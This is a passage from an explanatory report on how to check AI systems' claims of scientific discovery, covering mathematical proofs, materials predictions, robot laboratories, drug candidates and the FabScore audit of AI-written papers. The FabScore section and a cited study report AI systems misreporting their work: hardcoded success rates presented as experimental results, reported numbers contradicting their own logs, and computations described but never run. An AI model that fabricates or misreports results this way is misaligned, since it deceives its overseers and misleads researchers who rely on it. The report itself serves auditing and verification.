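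0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

A second, equally good and fully independent search would bring it down to about 4%. But two searches with similar models are not independent, because both are likely to miss the same untranslated or paywalled paper. Mathematicians have started posting searches that found nothing on Bloom's site, which at least lets others see where nobody has looked.

The 50% figure would be too high for a famous problem, because many experts would have looked for a solution and publicised any they found. Feng and colleagues suggest that AI systems repeat earlier work so often on the Erdős problems because the solutions were too simple to attract attention when people found them. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, and the paper's authors seem not to have known they had solved an Erdős problem.

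Problem 728, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, shows that a solution can be the first on record and still owe a lot to earlier work. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum member with a good record of finding earlier solutions could not find one, though one may still exist. Barreto, who helped to obtain the proof, stresses that it closely follows earlier human arguments. AI systems have since produced proofs that are more clearly original, including OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

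### The co-scientist and the stolen tails

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Most have a protein shell around their DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, make their own shells but need tails from phages to spread. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how the same cf-PICIs got into different species of bacteria. Their unpublished answer was that the shells pick up tails from various phages, which lets them enter a wider range of bacteria.

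The team put the question to Co-Scientist, Google's system of cooperating AI agents. Two days later, it returned a top-ranked hypothesis that matched their finding. Slashdot's *AI Cracks Superbug Problem In Two Days That Took Scientists Years* quotes a BBC report that the hypothesis "had not been published anywhere else". Gottweis, Weng and colleagues write that the system had received only minimal background information.

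That description omits that the system was given the team's 2023 paper on how these elements take phage tails to spread in nature. Penadés has said that everything was already published, but in different pieces, and that the system put them together.

Comparing the hypothesis with the 2023 paper element by element resolves much of the dispute. The paper had already reported that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, but not that they take them from phages of other species and so reach new hosts. On this evidence, no single document contained the whole hypothesis, so it was new to the record, although the user had supplied its central idea.

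Obviousness is harder to judge. Biologists know that a phage's tail largely determines which bacteria it can enter, so someone who had read the 2023 paper and was asked how the elements reach new species had good reason to think of different tails. But the specialists missed this because they had assumed that an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system may have reached the answer because it overlooked that assumption. That would still be useful to a laboratory, but it is weaker evidence of invention than the headlines suggested.

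Penadés explained in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team needed to set the system a question they had already explored. This let them check the answer immediately, but people who know an answer can easily phrase the question in a way that points towards it. Comparing the system's "two days" with the team's "years" is also unfair, because those years included the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true.

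The system's other hypotheses might be better evidence, because the team did not already know the answers. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) assessed the top five and report that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories, which is promising but does not yet confirm the hypotheses.

Co-Scientist's assessment of one of its own drug proposals is a better model for reporting novelty, because an overseer can check each part of it. Co-Scientist suggested the compound KIRA6 for a form of leukaemia, noted that researchers had already explored the compound's target in that disease but not with KIRA6, and rated the idea moderately novel.

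### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

MatterGen is a Microsoft AI system that generates crystal structures. Its developers report in *MatterGen* that they trained it on 608,000 stable materials. To show that the materials it predicts could be made in a laboratory, they chose TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and reported making it in a slightly different form. In that form the metal atoms are *disordered*, meaning that tantalum and chromium share the same positions in the crystal at random.

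Juelsholt argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026) that this material was already known. In 1971, chemists first reported a disordered compound with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and others published its structure in 1972. The dimensions of the two crystals' repeating blocks differ by at most 0.6%. Their descriptions look different because one is rotated by 90 degrees relative to the other, but once they are aligned, the atoms are in the same places, within the margin of error.

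The collection that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty included the older compound. The training data also contained three versions of it with the metals in fixed positions, because standard calculations cannot easily handle random ones. MatterGen's prediction also had fixed positions, with a repeating block three times as long, and the automatic comparison did not match it to the older compound. The novelty checker that counted one material 58 times for Claude Fable 5 had a similar weakness, and the automated A-Lab also had problems with disorder.

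MatterGen's predicted compound differs from the older one in its proportions. It has twice as much chromium as tantalum, and Juelsholt agrees that nobody had reported that exact composition. But chemists already knew that the two metals mix in a continuous range of proportions, so anyone could "discover" endless new compositions by changing the ratio slightly. Juelsholt would count one as an important discovery only if nobody had explored that part of the range or if the exact proportions gave better properties. Patent examiners reason similarly, and usually consider a value inside a known range obvious unless it has an unexpected benefit. MatterGen's compound was supposed to be very hard to compress, but its measured resistance to compression was 169 gigapascals, lower than the older compound's 181.

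Juelsholt also reanalysed the developers' X-ray data and concluded that they had not made the predicted composition. His fit gave 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, closer to the 1971 compound than to the prediction. The developers had treated the atoms as motionless, which is physically impossible, and this assumption distorts the estimated proportions. He warns that his figure could also be wrong, because he had no description of the instrument and had to guess at a correction.

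The evidence against this showcase is strong, but it does not show that MatterGen only repeats known materials. Juelsholt found no other previously reported compounds among its public predictions, apart from some iron-based oxides that are probably disordered versions of known structures. A specialist should therefore compare each promising structure with known disordered materials before anyone announces it as new.

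### What the model may have seen

Even if the public record contains no earlier version, a model may have recalled most of a result from its training data. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) argues that many claims of discovery by language models are not scientific because outsiders cannot refute them. Developers keep much of the training data private, and the same idea could appear there in other words or another language. They also keep updating their models, so even the team that ran an experiment may be unable to repeat it. People who claim discoveries often withhold the transcripts that would show what the user contributed, and they seldom report failed attempts.

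This goes too far when applied to claims of novelty on the public record, which a single earlier paper can refute, as Barreto found within hours. It is much stronger when applied to the claim that a model worked something out for itself. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many checks one kind of error-correcting code needs. After several faulty arguments, the model gave them an elegant proof that the number is at least half the size of the network in question. They found a matching construction themselves and thought they had a new theorem. Then they learned that Noga Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier, including exactly the same proof that GPT-5 had given.

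Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". They read their system's reasoning logs to check that it had not copied its four rediscovered solutions directly from the literature, but a log cannot show what a model absorbed in training.

Mossel proposes that developers publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself, and every prompt and response behind a discovery. Few companies would agree to all of this, and some of these disclosures would reveal more than others.

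*Searchable training data* would let people confirm that a model had seen a particular paper, such as Alon's. A search that found nothing would prove less, because the data might contain the same idea in different words. A search of the public record would usually find published work anyway, so the main benefit would be finding private or deleted text. A developer could let an independent examiner search the data without making the data public.

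*Dated snapshots*, or frozen copies of a model, let other people repeat an experiment. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester should run the experiment many times and report how often the model succeeds. The tester must also turn off web search, since the published result is now online. The tester can also ask the snapshot, in a separate conversation, whether it knows of any work on the question. When someone did this for Guruswami and Gopalan's problem, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper. A model that names no source may still have seen one.

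*Full transcripts* are the best evidence of what the user supplied. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole, and it wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. After solving a simpler version without the black hole, it answered the original question correctly. Lupsasca had already found the symmetries himself, and he published the conversation, so readers can see how much his warm-up question helped. One transcript may not be enough, because, as Mossel points out, many systems carry summaries from one conversation to the next. The claimant should disclose those too, or start with the memory empty.

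Transcripts and counts of failures also matter, because without them a reader would see only the successes. Feng and colleagues published their system's raw outputs and reported that, of the 200 answers they could definitely grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed and only 13 correctly solved the intended problem.

*Problems newer than the training data* give the best evidence that a model did not remember the answer. Sébastien Bubeck, then at OpenAI, tested GPT-5 Pro on a paper about gradient descent, a method that finds the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The question was how large the steps can be while each brings no more improvement than the one before. In suitable units, the paper's first version proved that steps up to 1 meet this condition and that some above 1.75 do not. A later version proved that all steps up to 1.75 meet it. Bubeck gave the model only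 the first version, and after 17 minutes it had a correct proof for steps up to 1.5.

The paper was too recent to be in the training data, and Bubeck checked that the model had not searched the web. The model's proof also differed from the one in the paper's later version. This is good evidence of reasoning, although it comes from one paper and Bubeck already knew an improvement existed when he asked for one. However, the result was not new to the public record, because the later version had already gone further.

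A recent date also gives less protection than it seems to, because a newly posed problem can be an old one in different words, and a developer may have added newer data in later training. Testers can avoid leaks of the answer by choosing a question that nobody is known to have answered, but they would then have to search the literature for an earlier solution, with the same risk of missing one.

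## Testing devices, materials and drug candidates in the laboratory

An AI system's proposal can pass every check on paper and still fail when somebody builds it. Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, and if a test is badly planned, the claimant and the tester may not agree on what it measured. In 1986 the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, tested a machine that was supposed to produce more energy than it consumed. The records of the test and the related lawsuit show in unusual detail what a fair test needs.

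### Joseph Newman's energy machine

The machine belonged to Joseph Newman, whose magnet and coil also failed at the European Patent Office. He applied for a US patent in 1980 and sued when the patent office refused. The judge asked William Schuyler, a former head of that office, to assess the evidence. Schuyler had reports from universities and elsewhere of tests in which the machine seemed to put out more electrical energy than its batteries supplied. The patent office countered with a Bureau employee's opinion that this was impossible. According to *Newman v. Quigg* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, 1989), Schuyler called the evidence for the machine "overwhelming" and thought Newman was entitled to a patent.

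Schuyler was wrong, but the patent office had given him no measurements to compare with Newman's. Kramer (1988), in *In Re Newman*, notes that the Bureau employee had neither seen nor tested the machine. A NASA physicist who had volunteered to help the patent office even came to believe that the machine's efficiency was well above 100%.

The judge did not accept Schuyler's conclusion and eventually ordered Newman to hand over a working model. Newman asked the Federal Circuit to intervene, which let the Bureau test the machine but not take it apart without his consent, because a tester can compare the energy going in and coming out without knowing how a machine works. An AI-designed device can be tested the same way if its owner wants to keep the design secret, provided the tester can rule out a hidden power source.

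### Where to measure the output

The machine reached the Bureau in January 1986 with unpacking instructions but no operating instructions. Robert Hebner, who led the tests, wrote to ask where the energy came out. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), Newman's lawyer replied with four pages from Newman's self-published book. The only relevant passage described a fluorescent tube connected across the coil, so Hebner concluded that he should measure there. Hebner asked Newman directly when he came to set up the machine in February, but Newman's lawyer advised him not to answer.

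In March the Bureau published its test protocol, under which the testers would connect resistors across the coil and measure the power reaching them. Newman raised no objection. He had insisted on the right to watch the tests, but in three months neither he nor a representative came.

### Why ordinary meters could go wrong

Newman's machine ran on 116 nine-volt batteries. In each turn of the magnet, a rotating switch reversed the batteries' connection to the coil twice and made and broke the circuit 24 times, so the current came in sharp pulses. Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986), in *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device*, found peaks up to about ten times the root-mean-square value (the steady level that would heat a resistor equally). Many meters give wrong readings on pulses like these.

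Suppose a battery delivers current in pulses of 10 amperes that take up 1% of the time, with no current between them. The average current is 0.1 amperes. A meter that can't register more than 3 amperes cuts off the top of every pulse and shows an average of 0.03 amperes, so the battery seems to supply only 30% of its real power. A machine running on that battery with a true efficiency of 60% would then appear to be 200% efficient.

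Meters can also err in the other direction. The heat in a resistor is proportional to the square of the current, so it is calculated from the root-mean-square value, which is 1 ampere for these pulses. A cheap meter that scales up the average as if the current were a sine wave would show 0.11 amperes, and heat calculated from that reading would be too low by a factor of 81.

The Bureau therefore used at least two instruments each for the input and the output. For the input, one wattmeter sampled the voltage and current at the same instants, multiplied each pair and averaged the results, while a second multiplied them with an analogue circuit. For the output, the testers used an amplifier circuit feeding a digital voltmeter, and a separate *thermal element*, in which a small heater warms a temperature sensor. A thermal element responds to heating, so the shape of the pulses affects its reading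 much less. The testers also tried an arrangement of two large resistors, which they knew gave readings about 10% too high.

### The results and the "back spikes"

The testers recorded 77 measurements, with efficiencies between 27% and 77%. The highest came from the two-resistor arrangement, and after correction it was 67%, give or take 6 points. The output did not exceed the input in any measurement. Sparks burned the tape on the rotating switch and lowered the efficiency, so the testers kept replacing the tape to give the machine its best chance.

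Nobody knew what normal readings for such a machine looked like, so Hebner and his colleagues checked their instruments in several other ways:

- They multiplied the nearly constant battery voltage by the average current. In one run this gave 4.2 watts, against 3.9 on the wattmeter.
- They measured the output again with one of the input wattmeters, and both instruments showed 4.2 watts.
- They disconnected the machine and ran a plain resistor from the batteries, to confirm that the meters showed the right direction of flow.
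- They sent a known signal through all the cables in their working positions, and the instruments agreed to within 1%.

At the trial in December 1986, the physicist Roger Hastings testified for Newman that the output should include heat in the coil and bearings. He put most weight on "back spikes", bursts of current at radio frequencies that he thought might be recharging the batteries. He and two other witnesses had seen apparently exhausted batteries recover after some time connected to the machine. The Bureau had filtered out the spikes as interference from the sparks and had not measured how long the batteries lasted.

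The Bureau could partly answer this, because the testers had separately measured the power above 8,000 hertz, which their filter removed, and found that it was less than 3% of the rest. The battery was supplying that power, so leaving it out made the machine look slightly better than it was. In the most favourable reading, the machine took in about 10 watts and lost 2.4, so the spikes would have had to return almost a quarter of the battery's power for the machine to break even. The batteries' apparent recovery also has an ordinary explanation. Alkaline batteries regain some voltage when they rest, and Newman's machine drew only about 5 thousandths of an ampere, which a battery too weak to drive a normal motor can supply for hours.

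Still, the Bureau made no measurements at the frequencies Hastings described. Running the batteries until they died would have made up for the missing measurements. The pack held very roughly 500 watt-hours when new, enough for about 100 hours at 5 watts. If the resistors had received 5,000 watt-hours before the batteries died, Newman would have had a strong case.

The judge accepted the Bureau's results in full and dismissed Newman's complaints about the tests as afterthoughts. He wrote that, at best, the evidence showed a machine that ran longer on dry batteries than others "which may or may not be comparable", and Newman had not applied to patent that. The application never mentioned the spikes, and its brief reference to current getting back into the battery described damage. The judge also inferred from Newman's refusal to cooperate that he expected the tests to fail. His refusal is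 weaker evidence than the measurements, because he had some reason to distrust the Bureau after one of its spokesmen criticised the machine to the press before anyone there had tested it. The Federal Circuit upheld the judgment in 1989.

### Rules for a fair test

Much of the argument at the trial was about what counted as output, which the two sides should have settled before testing the machine. Before a test, the claimant and the tester should write down the quantity to measure, where to measure it and what number would count as success. The claimant can object at that stage, and the tester should take the objection seriously. An objection raised only after a bad result may still be right, but it is a new claim and needs a new test.

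The tester should choose the instruments, because even an honest inventor may have used an unsuitable meter for years without knowing it and will suggest using it again. Agreement between two instruments that work on different principles is better evidence than a hundred readings from one of them.

The place of measurement matters just as much for a material. The C₃H film that Claude Fable 5 proposed for cooling chips is only a few atoms thick, assumed here to be one nanometre. Heat passing straight through it also crosses a contact on each side, and even a very good contact resists heat about as much as 20 nanometres of a material with a conductivity of 20 watts per metre-kelvin. A tester who measured straight through the film and ignored the contacts would get about 0.5 watts per metre-kelvin, whether the film's true conductivity was 20 or 660. Measuring heat flow along the film, from one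 edge to the other, would show the difference. If the protocol specifies only "measure the thermal conductivity", the claimant could reject a result measured through the film, and the tester could reject one measured along it. The chip maker should also decide which direction it cares about, since a film that only spreads heat sideways may not get it out of the stack.

### The A-Lab

In November 2023 the A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley, California, appeared to have shown that machines could make and confirm new materials with hardly any human help. The original count was 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days (Chemistry World, 2024). *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) explains how the system worked.

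The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals. The developers chose compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly stable, meaning that rearranging their atoms into other compounds would release little or no energy. Models trained on published recipes proposed the ingredients and the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground the product.

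The A-Lab then had to find out what it had made. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at particular angles, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The system interpreted the pattern in stages:

1. For each target, it trained a neural network on simulated patterns of known crystals containing the same elements, and of the target itself. It made 200 versions of each pattern, with imperfections like those in real samples.
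2. A hundred randomly thinned copies of the network voted on which crystals were in the sample. The share of votes served as the confidence.
3. A second program carried out *Rietveld refinement*, which calculates the pattern that a proposed structure should give and adjusts details such as the size of its repeating block until the calculated and measured patterns agree as closely as possible.
4. If the target made up more than half the sample, the system counted it as a success. Otherwise it tried another recipe.

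A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They examined 43 products, including two that had needed human help. Of the 36 that the A-Lab's developers had classed as full successes, 18 had calculated patterns that fitted the measurements very badly. In 24 cases, the prediction was an ordered version of a compound already known in a disordered form, in which metals share positions, and there was no evidence that the A-Lab had made the ordered version. In eight cases, the developers had replaced the predicted structure with a different one, usually disordered, before fitting it. Three products were correctly identified but already known. Many products had more than one of these problems.

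One of the clearest examples is Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel. In the predicted crystal, the two metals occupy separate positions, which should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern had no such peak. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and that the crystal's repeating block shrinks steadily from 4.214 ångströms to 4.172 as nickel replaces magnesium. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203 ångströms, about a quarter of the way to pure nickel oxide. A quarter of the metal in the recipe was nickel, so the robots had almost certainly made this known mixture instead of the predicted crystal.

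X-rays can't always show whether the atoms in a crystal are ordered. The A-Lab also reported an oxide of lead, tin and antimony in which the tin and antimony were ordered. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has only one fewer electron than an antimony atom, so the ordered and disordered crystals give almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the data with a known disordered compound plus some tin oxide.

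Their main criticism is that the A-Lab tested whether its target could explain the pattern, when it should also have tested whether any known material could. If a chemist heats three elements hoping to make a compound of all three, the alternatives include compounds of each pair, leftover ingredients and contamination. The overseer can ask for a list of these before the experiment and require the claimant to rule out each one. This is especially important when a program does the matching, because it can't suggest a disordered version of a crystal that isn't in its data.

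### What the correction settled

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, published extra data in December 2023 to defend the results. He agreed that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The formal correction, *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), did not appear until January 2026. It removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. The developers reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work, which confirmed 36 of the 40 and left the other four inconclusive. The developers also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science".

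The two sides agree more than the headlines suggested. The A-Lab's developers count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known material. The laboratory succeeded with 63% of its targets by the developers' definition, but it may well have made no new materials by the critics' definition, as they claim, and the correction does not contest this. The two sides still partly disagree about the quality of the fits. The developers checked the 36 patterns by hand and found that none could be explained without the target, but Leeman and colleagues had found other explanations for many of them. The critics had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they say that their own fits are not definitive.

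*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that each project state whether it is reporting a design, a synthesized material, a measured property or a confirmed claim. The A-Lab had made materials, but its paper was widely read as reporting confirmed discoveries.

### A stricter test of 34 predictions

A University of Florida group has since tested computed predictions using a clearer definition of success. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) took 34 compounds from three large databases and tried to make them by melting the elements together in an electric arc. They counted an attempt as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

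| What formed | Number of compounds |
|---|---|
| The predicted ordered structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another mixture in which elements share positions | 1 |
| Several other substances | 11 |
| Something the group could not identify | 4 |

Three of the six in the first row were clearly new, or 9% of the total. Two were already known, and the sixth had a structure already known for the same elements in different proportions. The databases had not flagged the two known ones. One of them, a compound of yttrium, tin and copper, was listed as "theoretical" in the Materials Project although a standard catalogue of real crystals contained it. The A-Lab's developers had relied on that label when choosing their targets.

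The databases also contradicted one another. One rated Ti₂Pt₈Ge, which did not form, as stable by a wide margin, while another rated it so unstable that it should break up into other compounds. An overseer can compare databases for free, and can also use a model that estimates a compound's risk of being disordered from its formula alone. The model put that risk at about 20% for each of the three new compounds and at 90% for an alloy of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium that did turn out disordered. But a low risk of disorder did not guarantee a stable compound, since several rated at 1% broke up into other substances.

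The 9% success rate applies only to the one method of synthesis the group used, and some of the missing compounds might form by another route. Other trials the group describes range from no successes in 15 attempts, for a set of sulphides and selenides, to 15 in 16. The group with 15 successes worked within a single, well-understood family of compounds and calculated the competing compounds itself instead of relying on a database.

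With only three real successes in 34 attempts, an automatic analysis that recognised all three but wrongly confirmed a quarter of the 31 failures would report about 11 new materials. A specialist would catch most of these mistakes by rechecking only the apparent successes by hand, which takes far less work than rechecking everything.

### Drug candidates that work in a dish

Biologists have tested proposals from several AI systems in the laboratory. The best-known example is probably Robin, a set of AI agents built by the non-profit FutureHouse. In May 2025 Ghareeb and colleagues reported that Robin had searched for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested helping cells behind the retina to clear away debris. People carried out the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and proposed more drugs. One of these, ripasudil, made cultured retinal cells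 engulf more material. Ghareeb and colleagues called this a "novel treatment".

The experiment supports a much smaller claim, which is that ripasudil increases one activity of one type of cell in a dish. Before anyone can call it a treatment, researchers need to show that:

- enough of the drug reaches the cells in a living eye. Doctors in Japan already prescribe ripasudil as eye drops for glaucoma, but the retina is at the back of the eye;
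- clearing more debris slows the disease, which develops over years;
- patients can take the drug for that long without harm;
- patients who take it keep more of their sight than similar patients who don't.

Only a clinical trial can show whether a drug candidate works in people. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved, and most of those had already worked in cells and animals.

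Google's Co-Scientist has had similar results. Its leukaemia candidate, KIRA6, suppressed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Many substances too toxic to give patients, such as bleach, can also do that, so the important comparison is with the effect on healthy cells at a dose the body can tolerate. In a project on liver scarring, Guan and colleagues used small lumps of laboratory-grown human liver tissue to test drugs against three types of target that Co-Scientist had proposed. Drugs against two of the three reduced the scarring. That is encouraging, but three is too few to estimate how often the system is right. The phage hypothesis doesn't help with that estimate, because the Imperial team already knew the answer.

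A screen of many drugs will also produce some hits by chance. If a laboratory tests 30 useless drugs and accepts any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, it should expect one or two false hits. If it repeats the test on those hits with fresh cells, the expected number of false hits falls below 0.1. The tester should treat some cells with the solvent alone, in case the solvent causes the effect, and others with a drug already known to work, to confirm that the experiment can detect an effect. Whoever reads the results should not know which dish received which treatment.

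The control group must also consist of real people. *Anticipating hallucinated scientific discoveries in biology* (2026), from the French research agency CEA, warns that a small invented detail in molecular data could point to a sign of disease that doesn't exist and waste a clinical trial. CEA considers it too risky to add AI-generated patients to the group with the disease, but acceptable to add them to the healthy group, where errors would only make the controls more varied. But if the generated controls vary less than real people do, or all differ from real people in the same way, ordinary variation among the patients will look like a sign of disease.

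### How accurate Kosmos was

Kosmos, a later system from the company Edison Scientific, works mainly on data that researchers already have. It can spend up to 12 hours alternating between analysing a dataset and reading papers, and then writes a report. In November 2025 Mitchener and colleagues published the judgments of independent scientists on 102 statements from its reports. The scientists found 79% of them accurate, but the rate depended heavily on the type of statement:

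| Type of statement | Accurate | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85% |
| Claim about the literature | 23 | 28 | 82% |
| Interpretation combining several results | 11 | 19 | 58% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Interpretations still matter most to an overseer, because a claim of discovery is nearly always one. For example, "gene A is more active in older cells" can be correct even if "gene A makes cells age" is false. The scientists also judged whether the statements were right based on the available data and papers, but a laboratory would have to switch gene A off to find out whether it makes cells age.

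Mitchener and colleagues highlight seven findings from Kosmos, three of which match results that other researchers had obtained but that Kosmos did not consult during its run. These matches are better evidence than the accuracy scores because the answers existed independently of Kosmos. They would be stronger evidence if the developers had chosen the seven questions in advance and reported every outcome, because readers can't tell how many other findings failed to match anything.

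### Blind prediction

Structural biologists solved much of this problem in 1994, when they started a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so many groups have tried to calculate it from the protein's amino acid sequence. Before CASP, a group could publish a method that did well on proteins whose shapes were already known, and nobody could tell whether it would work on others.

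Every two years, the organisers collect protein sequences from laboratories that have just worked out the proteins' shapes, or are about to, but have not published them. Contestants submit predicted shapes by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental shapes, without knowing which group made which. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. A prediction with 70%, 90%, 98% and 100% within those distances would score 89.5.

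Withholding the answers matters because people adjust a method until it performs well. If 100 useless methods each guess at random whether 20 materials will conduct electricity, each has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, so around two of them probably will. Those two will look impressive if their developer publishes only them, but on 20 new materials each should get about 10 right. The developer may not have cheated, since people normally improve software by trying many versions and keeping the best.

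In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 at CASP, a protein-structure prediction contest, close to the accuracy of experiments and far ahead of the other groups. Scientists accepted the result almost immediately because the correct structures had not been published beforehand, even though the method was largely a neural network whose workings nobody could follow. The success of deep learning did not carry over to RNA. When CASP added RNA in 2022, the best predictions came from groups that relied on human expertise, and the deep-learning methods did worse.

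Blind prediction works only if someone will determine the true answer, and the organisers have to check the targets for near-copies of known cases. A protein closely related to a published one is much easier to predict, so CASP groups its targets by difficulty. A materials contest would have to do the same for disordered versions of known crystals, or a system could score well by predicting compounds that chemists made decades earlier.

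A company can test an AI system against its own unpublished measurements. Suppose a chip maker has measured the thermal conductivity of 20 films. It can give the system the recipes, ask it to predict each film's conductivity, and compare the predictions with its measurements before paying anyone to make a film of C₃H. If the system is wrong by a factor of ten on half of the films, its prediction of 660 for C₃H is hardly worth testing. If it is close on all 20, the prediction is worth testing, though it could still be wrong if C₃H is unlike any of those films.

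## Re-running the code and data behind AI-written research

Many AI-generated claims rest on computer experiments, which an overseer who has the files can check without a laboratory. An AI system that writes a research paper also leaves behind a bibliography, a program and the logs of its runs. The useful checks, from cheapest to most expensive, are:

1. *Do the cited works exist?* A script can look up every reference within minutes.
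2. *Do the numbers in the text match the logs?* Someone compares each figure in the paper with the file that recorded it.
3. *Does the code do what the method section describes?* A programmer has to read both, which can take hours.
4. *Does a clean re-run give the same result?* Someone installs the code on a fresh machine and runs it on the original data, which can cost as much as the first experiment did.
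5. *Does the result survive new data?* Someone has to collect data that the system has never seen, or have kept some back from the start.

If a paper fails an early check, later checks are rarely worth the effort. But a successful re-run doesn't replace reading the code, because a program whose author typed in a success rate of 85% will print 85% on every machine.

Logs are useful only if the computer wrote them during the run. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) confirmed ten responses in which a model reported the result of a computation it had never run. The search covered only certain phrases, so it may have missed others. If the claimant supplies no code or logs, an overseer can do little more than check whether the tables fit the text. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) describes a program that does this, but recommends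 it only for choosing which papers a person should examine.

### FabScore

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, automated the checks on numbers and code. They gave each paper and its files to a coding agent, a language model that can read files and run programs. The agent works in four stages:

1. It lists every numerical result in the tables and results sections, and every figure, as a separate claim.
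2. It reads the code and logs, looking for contradictions with the paper. This settles some claims without running anything.
3. It runs the relevant experiments for the remaining claims.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

A claim is *verified* if the code or a run supports it. It is unverifiable if there are *no code files* for it or *insufficient evidence*. The other three verdicts are types of fabrication, in which the program used different data from the paper's (*data fabrication*), followed a different procedure (*experiment fabrication*) or produced different numbers (*result fabrication*). If a claim has several of these faults, the agent records the one that comes earliest in the experiment.

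Chen and colleagues collected 144 papers from three AI systems and a conference. AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, edits code templates that people supply, while MLR-Agent starts without any. FARS is a newer system of several cooperating agents. The conference, Agents4Science, was held in 2025 for papers with an AI system as the main author, although people also took part.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
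|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Of all 6,978 claims, the agent verified half, judged 21% to be fabricated and could not settle 29%. The fabrication rate for the accepted conference papers is misleadingly low because the agent could not check most of their claims. Of the claims in those papers that it could settle, it judged 37% to be fabricated. An overseer who compares fabrication rates should therefore also ask what share of the claims could be checked, since a claimant can lower the rate by leaving out the code.

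Experiment fabrication accounted for 1,174 of the 1,479 fabricated claims. In 45% of those, the program used a simulated or typed-in value in place of part of the experiment. One conference paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, give or take 4.5 points, defined as the share of attempts that reached the goal. The script had started from 0.85 and added random noise. Another 24% came from formulas that gave wrong values, an error human programmers also make. "Fabrication" here means only that the paper and the files don't match. Chen and colleagues tested no human-written papers for comparison.

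Result fabrications were much easier to find. In 86% of them, the reported number contradicted a log already in the files, so no re-run was needed. Even FARS had a paper that reported an improvement of about 10 percentage points when its results file recorded 2.2. FARS's low overall fabrication rate is still good evidence that automated research need not contain many fabrications. In *FARS* (2026), human experts also reviewed the system's papers, and the developers audited them against their source files.

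To test the agent's judgment, six AI researchers examined the fabrications it had reported in 30 of the papers. Two researchers assessed each reported fabrication separately and then agreed on a verdict. With Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent, they confirmed 142 of 144 fabrications, or 98.6%, and agreed with its choice of type in 84% of those. With OpenAI's Codex, they confirmed 270 of 337, or 80%. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because it raised fewer false alarms.

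The FabScore evaluation did not measure how many fabrications Claude Code missed, but a comparison with Codex gives a rough idea. If both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code missed at least 128 of the 270 fabrications that Codex found and the experts confirmed. The overall fabrication rate of 21% is therefore probably too low. A FabScore fabrication verdict is good grounds for rejecting a number, but a paper with no such verdicts may still contain fabrications.

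### Google's Chain-of-Evidence audit

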